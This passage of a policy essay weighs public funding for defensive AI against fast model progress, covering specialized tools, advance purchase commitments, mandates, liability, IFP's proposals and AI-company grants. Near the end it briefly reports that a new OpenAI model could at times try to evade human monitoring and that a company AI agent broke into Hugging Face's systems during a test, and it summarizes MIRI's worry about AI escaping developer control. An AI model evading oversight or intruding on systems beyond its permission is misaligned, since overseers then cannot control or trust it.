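Progress may also be accelerating. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR, an organization that evaluates AI models and had access to Anthropic's internal data, estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. At that speed, a three-year program would have to cope with six years of progress at the earlier rate. The estimate covers only one company, and outsiders cannot fully check it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

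Faster AI progress on well-specified tasks could help attackers sooner than it helps with the slowest part of protection. Breaking into a network is a well-specified task because the attacker can tell whether it has worked, while getting a hospital to approve an update for an old scanner is not.

### Why the next model may overtake a specialized tool

The main objection to public programs for defensive AI follows from this speed:

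1. Training that makes a general model better at writing code also makes it better at finding software flaws, exploiting them and repairing them.
2. Attackers and defenders both get access to such models sooner or later.
3. A public program builds a specialized tool around the models available when it starts, and the tool does its job better than those models can do it alone.
4. Before long, a new general model does the job better than the tool. Defenders would have had that model anyway, so the program gave them a short lead or none.

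Suppose the tool performs as well as a general model that scores *h* points higher on Epoch's index than the model inside it. If the index rises by *g* points a year and the tool takes *t* years to build, its lead after completion lasts

*h*/*g* − *t* years

If *h* is 21 (an invented figure) and *g* is 14, a tool that takes one year to build stays ahead for six months after completion, and one that takes three years is out of date 18 months before it is finished. If *g* doubles to 28, even the one-year tool arrives three months too late.

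ARIA canceled an £18 million award partly because commercial models were already gaining the abilities it had planned to fund. Some supporters of public spending share this concern. IFP's *The Great Refactor* (2025) proposes using AI to translate 100 million lines of open-source code into Rust, a programming language that prevents most memory errors. It advises against spending heavily on specialized translation software, because general models will probably learn to do more of the work by themselves.

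The plan's budget depends on that prediction. IFP allows $100 million to rewrite 100 million lines of code, or $1 per line. In a keynote at a security conference, Wallach (2026) cited an industry estimate of $1 trillion to rewrite a billion lines, or $1,000 per line. IFP's budget is therefore realistic only if AI does nearly all of the rewriting.

Sometimes a funder should wait for better AI models to make a project less expensive. In August 2025, *Preparing for Launch* said that proving the security of all the software in critical infrastructure would be extremely expensive, but that better models might suddenly make it affordable. Fourteen months later, Anthropic and Theorem published proofs for 123 software libraries. These cover much less than *Preparing for Launch* envisioned, but they show how quickly the price can fall.

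Waiting leaves people exposed to attacks, however. Suppose making a program safe costs $1 million today and will cost $500,000 next year. Waiting saves $500,000, so it is worthwhile only if attacks during the year would do less than $500,000 of damage. IFP suggests that governments use the time to measure what models can do and speed up their own slow software purchasing.

The objection is weaker when a tool can work with any model. In the formula, the lead runs out because the tool stays tied to its original model. The lead can last if the tool's makers can swap in each new model and the tool still adds something to it. Trail of Bits did roughly this when it moved from its contest system to a newer commercial model but kept its experts and kept checking the model's findings. A funder could require such swaps in the contract.

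### What better models do not supply

Public money keeps its value longer when it pays for things that better AI models make more useful, such as data. In *Public Data for Health*, Mahajan and Trefethen (2026) point out that AI can make progress in parts of mathematics without new observations, but they expect many medical breakthroughs to need more data as well as better models. They argue that some valuable datasets may never exist because no single institution has enough reason or money to create them. Both work for the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, and the foundation is giving more than $125 million for such datasets. A similar argument applies to defensive technology. *The Launch Sequence*, IFP's collection of project proposals, includes one to gather the genetic data that AI would need to detect new pathogens reliably.

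The makers of deepfake detectors had little reason to fund independent testing. Such testing also becomes more valuable as models improve, because every new model needs a new test.

Better models make software maintenance more urgent too. Anthropic's Mythos Preview found nearly 3,900 serious flaws in open-source software, according to Help Net Security's *IBM and Red Hat are betting $5 billion* (2026). The Linux Foundation announced $12.5 million in grants for open-source security. The donors, according to Flynn's *Our latest investment in open source security for the AI era*, are Google, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft with its subsidiary GitHub, and OpenAI. The grants come to about $3,200 per flaw. IFP assumes that fixing a flaw costs about $3,000, so fixing one model's discoveries could use up almost the whole sum. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) also pays for this kind of work,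 including at OpenMRS, an open-source medical records system.

Filtering the air in a hospital requires physical equipment, which an AI model cannot replace. This equipment takes time to make and install, so governments have to buy it before an emergency. IFP recommends far-UVC, a kind of ultraviolet light that can kill airborne viruses, but warns that installing it would be slow compared with the spread of the worst pandemics.

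Finally, many defenders need people who can help them. Operators of critical infrastructure have long lacked the budget, staff and time to improve their security, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026). Staff at a water plant with free access to a better model would still have to learn to use it, so public money may do more good by paying for an engineer who visits 20 plants.

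Premise 5 therefore holds better for some lessons than for others. DARPA's early work on RNA and seismology suggests that public money can prepare a technology years before anyone needs it. This lesson applies poorly to AI software, which companies already improve in less time than most agencies take to sign a contract. The lesson that people are slow to adopt protection does apply well to AI, and it becomes more important as attackers speed up.

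### Purchase commitments, mandates and liability

Protection can fall short because too few people invent it, too few will pay for it, or users are slow to adopt it. Other government policies may suit the last two problems better than investment does.

| Policy | Main failure it addresses | Main weakness as AI speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| Investment, prizes and research programs | Too little invention | A new model may overtake the result |
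| Advance purchase commitment | Too little demand | The agreed price may become far too high |
| Legal mandate | Slow uptake | Rules take years to write and may require outdated methods |
| Liability | Too little demand, because buyers ignore harm to others | Courts act after the harm |

In an advance purchase commitment, a funder promises to buy or subsidize a product that meets a stated standard. In the best-known example, five governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion in 2009 to subsidize poor countries' vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. Each participating company had to supply an agreed number of doses a year for ten years at no more than $3.50 each. The donors added $3.50 per dose at the start so that companies could recover the cost of expanding their factories.

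Each company's share of the $1.5 billion matched its share of a target of 200 million doses a year. GSK and Pfizer each agreed in 2010 to supply 30 million doses a year, or 15% of the target, so each could earn $225 million in subsidies. At $3.50 per dose, the subsidy covered about 64 million doses, roughly a fifth of the 300 million each company would supply over ten years. If a vaccine had failed to meet the standard, the donors would have paid its maker nothing.

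The economists Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder, who had advised on the design, assessed the results in *Advance Market Commitments* (2020). Coverage in the poor countries caught up with the global rate almost five years faster than it did for a rotavirus vaccine, which had no such commitment. This is encouraging but not conclusive, since the two vaccines differed in other ways. The charity Médecins Sans Frontières objected that much of the money went to two large companies for vaccines they had already developed. The commitment probably did more to expand production than to encourage invention, so it is better evidence that such commitments can make up for weak demand than that they can bring about new products.

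A purchase commitment copes well when better AI models overtake the one a company started with, because it pays for a result. Suppose a government promises $50,000 for each small hospital whose software a company keeps up to date for a year. The company can switch to a better model at any time. But if AI cuts the cost of the job from $40,000 to $4,000, the government will still owe $50,000. It could limit the overpayment by holding a new auction every year, though companies would then be less certain of their future income.

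Legal mandates address slow uptake most directly. From December 2027, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act will require makers of most connected products to supply security updates, normally for at least five years. The act excludes medical devices, which have their own rules, and does not require hospitals to install updates. A mandate costs the government little, but it works only if the technology already exists, and it does not give a small hospital the staff to comply. IFP suggests a milder version, in which federal purchasing guidelines would favor software that prevents memory errors.

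Liability makes companies pay for harm they would otherwise ignore. In the earlier example, a security tool cost a company $100, saved it $60 and saved other people $80. If courts made the company pay for a share *L* of the harm to others, it would buy the tool when

60 + 80 × *L* > 100

so *L* would have to be more than half. That is a demanding condition when victims often cannot tell whose computer an attack came through. Liability also works poorly for catastrophes, because a company with $1 billion cannot pay for $100 billion of damage. It could even discourage the volunteers who maintain free software, and a revised EU directive on defective products therefore exempts free software that people develop outside a business.

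### The Launch Sequence

IFP's collection contains some of the most detailed proposals for public spending on defensive AI. One of them, *Operation Patchlight* (2025), proposes $2.4 billion in public funding over three years. That averages $800 million a year, more than 50 times what the AI Cyber Challenge spent on prizes. Non-profit organizations would receive $1.4 billion to find and fix flaws in open-source code, with the yearly amount rising from $100 million to $1 billion. Companies and non-profits that build AI tools for critical infrastructure would receive the other $1 billion. IFP also wants AI companies to provide at least $1 billion a year in free or cheap AI for five years.

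*Operation Patchlight* addresses premise 4, on uptake, better than most earlier programs. IFP imagines an assistant that would help a hospital administrator install patches, suggest changes when an update conflicts with other software, and write the paperwork. This could reduce the delay, but the administrator would still need permission to act.

Since 2025, it has become less certain that public money would add to what private companies would do anyway (premise 2). Companies have started to provide some of what IFP wanted the government to arrange. OpenAI, for example, has offered $1 billion in subsidized security tools and support. IBM and Red Hat are spending $5 billion on a project to test and distribute repairs for open-source software, but they will sell the service by subscription, so it will mainly protect organizations that can pay. The strongest remaining case for public money is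 therefore in paying for staff and helping small operators.

*The Great Refactor* does well on premise 1, because a library without memory errors gives an attacker nothing useful. IFP admits that attackers would turn to other methods, such as tricking employees, and that many organizations would be slow to install the new code.

IFP estimates that the project would save about $2 billion. It assumes that attackers exploit 0.5% of flaws, at an average cost of $4.8 million, and that each repair costs $3,000. Avoiding one flaw would therefore save an average of $27,000, so the estimate implies that the project would remove about 74,000 memory flaws and prevent attackers from exploiting about 370 of them. The second figure looks high, since the US cybersecurity agency CISA added only about 240 flaws in all kinds of software to its list of exploited flaws in 2025. But even if the estimate is ten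 times too high, the project would save $200 million and cost $100 million.

These proposals do not have to wait for Congress. In a 2026 call for new ideas, IFP offered to help people whose proposals it selected connect with philanthropic funders and find someone to lead the project.

### Living with AI that has already spread

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) assume that some dangerous AI abilities will spread. They argue that restricting models becomes harder as more developers can build them, and that restrictions block good uses along with bad ones. They recommend complementing restrictions with adaptation, which they define as reducing the harm from a given AI ability once a given number of people have it. Society can adapt by avoiding harmful uses, defending against them or remedying the damage.

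A hospital could do all three. It could take old machines off the internet so that fewer attackers reach them, repair its software so that fewer attacks work, and practice with paper records so that a successful attack does less damage. Expected harm is roughly

number of attempts × chance of success × damage per success

If there are 10 attempts a year, each with a 40% chance of success, and each success causes $5 million of damage, the expected harm is $20 million a year. Halving only the chance of success reduces this to $10 million, while halving all three numbers reduces it to $2.5 million.

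The approach fits premise 5 well, because paper records work however capable the attacker's AI is. It also shows that protection does not have to come from new technology. The difficulty is that it takes time to put in place. IFP describes an "adaptation buffer" between when the leading companies first see a new ability and when it becomes widely available. In 2025, openly available models trailed the best ones by 6 to 10 months on cybersecurity tasks. No government could plan and complete a three-year program in that time, but it could carry out a plan it had already made. For instance, IFP suggests that early signs of dangerous biological abilities in a new model could trigger a build-up of protective equipment and more testing of wastewater for pathogens.

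### Resilience money from AI companies

Private funds linked to AI companies are now larger than many public programs. In March 2026, the OpenAI Foundation pledged $1 billion in grants (Beaty, 2026, *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion*). The foundation's chair, Taylor, describes this in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* as at least $1 billion over a year across all its programs, including early spending from a $25 billion commitment to curing diseases and AI resilience. Zaremba, who leads the resilience program, wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* that it was finalizing more than $130 million in grants. That is almost as much as the combined budgets of ARIA's Safeguarded AI and Scaling Trust.

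The foundation's stated priorities are mostly protective, so it meets premise 3 better than In-Q-Tel does. Zaremba wants to focus on defenders with few resources and on biological protection that works against any pathogen, such as cleaner indoor air. The program also funds work on the safety of AI models and on how AI affects young people. But a foundation that controls an AI company has a conflict of interest when it funds independent tests of that company's models. A public funder could pay for those tests instead and leave some of the air-cleaning research to the foundation.

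OpenAI made a separate commitment in September 2026, when its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* promised $1 billion in subsidized access to its security models and products, training and technical support for essential services. The commitment resembles the yearly contribution that *Operation Patchlight* had asked AI companies to make, but it consists of credit for OpenAI's own products, which the company wants customers to use within six months, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders*. IFP notes that credit costs AI companies less than its face value because they sell their services at a profit. The OpenAI and Anthropic contributions to Britain's biosecurity laboratory, worth up to £200 million, also consist of credits and access to models.

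Credit can still be very useful to a water company that could not otherwise afford the tools. But the company might come to depend on them and then be unable to pay when the six months end. A government could reduce that risk by paying for the following years, provided the company may choose any supplier.

OpenAI's announcement also shows how one company can strengthen both attackers and defenders. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026), OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Astra on the same day it offered the subsidy. It called Astra its most capable model and said it could at times try to evade human monitoring. In July, one of the company's AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test.

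### Dangers that defenses may not cover

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works to prevent human extinction from AI, doubts that this spending would be enough. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, it argues that technologies such as biological weapons may be much easier to use than to defend against. If advanced AI spreads widely, some of its users will be terrorists who are willing to die. Threats of retaliation will not stop them, so defenders would need working protection against every such weapon.

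Defenses would struggle to hold in every field at once. If defenses in each of five fields had an independent 90% chance of holding, all five would hold only 59% of the time. MIRI also worries about AI systems that escape their developers' control, and neither air filters nor safer code would align those systems' goals with human goals.

IFP partly agrees about biology. It thinks faster defense may be enough in cybersecurity, but that some biological dangers also require keeping certain materials and abilities away from attackers, for example by screening DNA orders. MIRI likewise says that strict supply chain controls could make a defensive strategy more workable, but would require much more government involvement. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) also relies on keeping AI chips and dangerous abilities away from terrorists, and on threats of sabotage to restrain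 rival states. It argues that managing AI risk is not mainly a technical challenge. For instance, engineers can add a location check to a chip, but governments still have to enforce the export rules.

MIRI makes a good case against relying on defensive technology alone, but this is only a weak argument against funding it, since protection that works in four fields out of five still prevents a great deal of harm. MIRI would prefer that governments build the ability to halt dangerous AI development everywhere, which would depend on better checks on AI chips. Public money for verification technology could therefore be worthwhile even if MIRI is right about the limits of defense.
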